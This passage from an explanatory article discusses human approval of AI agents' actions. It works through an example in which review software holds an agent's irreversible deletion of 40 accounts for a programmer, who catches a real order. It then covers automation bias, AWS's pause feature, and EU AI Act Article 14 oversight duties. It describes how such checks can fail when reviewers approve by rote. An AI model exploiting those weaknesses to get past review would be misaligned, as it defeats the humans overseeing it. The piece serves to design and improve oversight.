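3. The agent now proposes to delete 40 accounts by number. All of them are on the list, so the command is within the limits. But restoring a backup would lose every order placed since, so the software treats the deletion as irreversible and asks the programmer.
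4. The screen shows the original limits and the 40 accounts, and states that the command would also delete three orders placed this week. It asks what could go wrong and what would show whether it has.
5. The programmer writes, "A colleague may have used a test account for a real order. Check the payments." One of the three orders turns out to be real.
6. The programmer rejects the command and asks the agent to deactivate the accounts instead. That is easy to undo, so it needs only the automatic check.

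The software stops the worst mistake without taking up anyone's attention. The programmer adds the knowledge, which the software didn't have, that colleagues sometimes use test accounts for real orders. But the programmer's answer depends heavily on what the screen shows. Without the line about the three orders, the programmer might have written "wrong accounts", seen that all 40 were on the list, and approved.

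The programmer could also have typed "none" at step 4 and deleted the real order, so the company would still need planted test cases to find out whether people read these screens.

### What products and the law require

No agent product seems to require reviewers to name a risk or predict an action before approving it, and there seems to be no published trial of either method on an agent's real commands. The closest experiment, by Ghosh and colleagues, used plans for writing tasks.

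Companies could build such a review with existing tools. AWS describes a feature that pauses an agent and sends the proposed action to the company's own application, which can handle it however the company chooses, including by asking the reviewer a question. AWS also advises companies to record the reviewer's reasons, but doesn't require a written reason before approval.

The main legal duty in the European Union comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI built into some regulated products. An agent that tidies a shop's database would probably not count. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias,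 and override its output or stop the system.

The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's October 2026 briefing *AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and most are still in development.

Article 14 specifies what reviewers must be able to do but generally leaves the method open, so it neither requires nor forbids forced responses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for focusing on AI providers and giving too little attention to design and context as causes of automation bias. Making reviewers aware of the bias does little to reduce it if they still have hundreds of prompts to answer.

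The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, nobody may act on an identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The nurses at the children's hospital in Sydney almost never followed a similar rule requiring independent checks.
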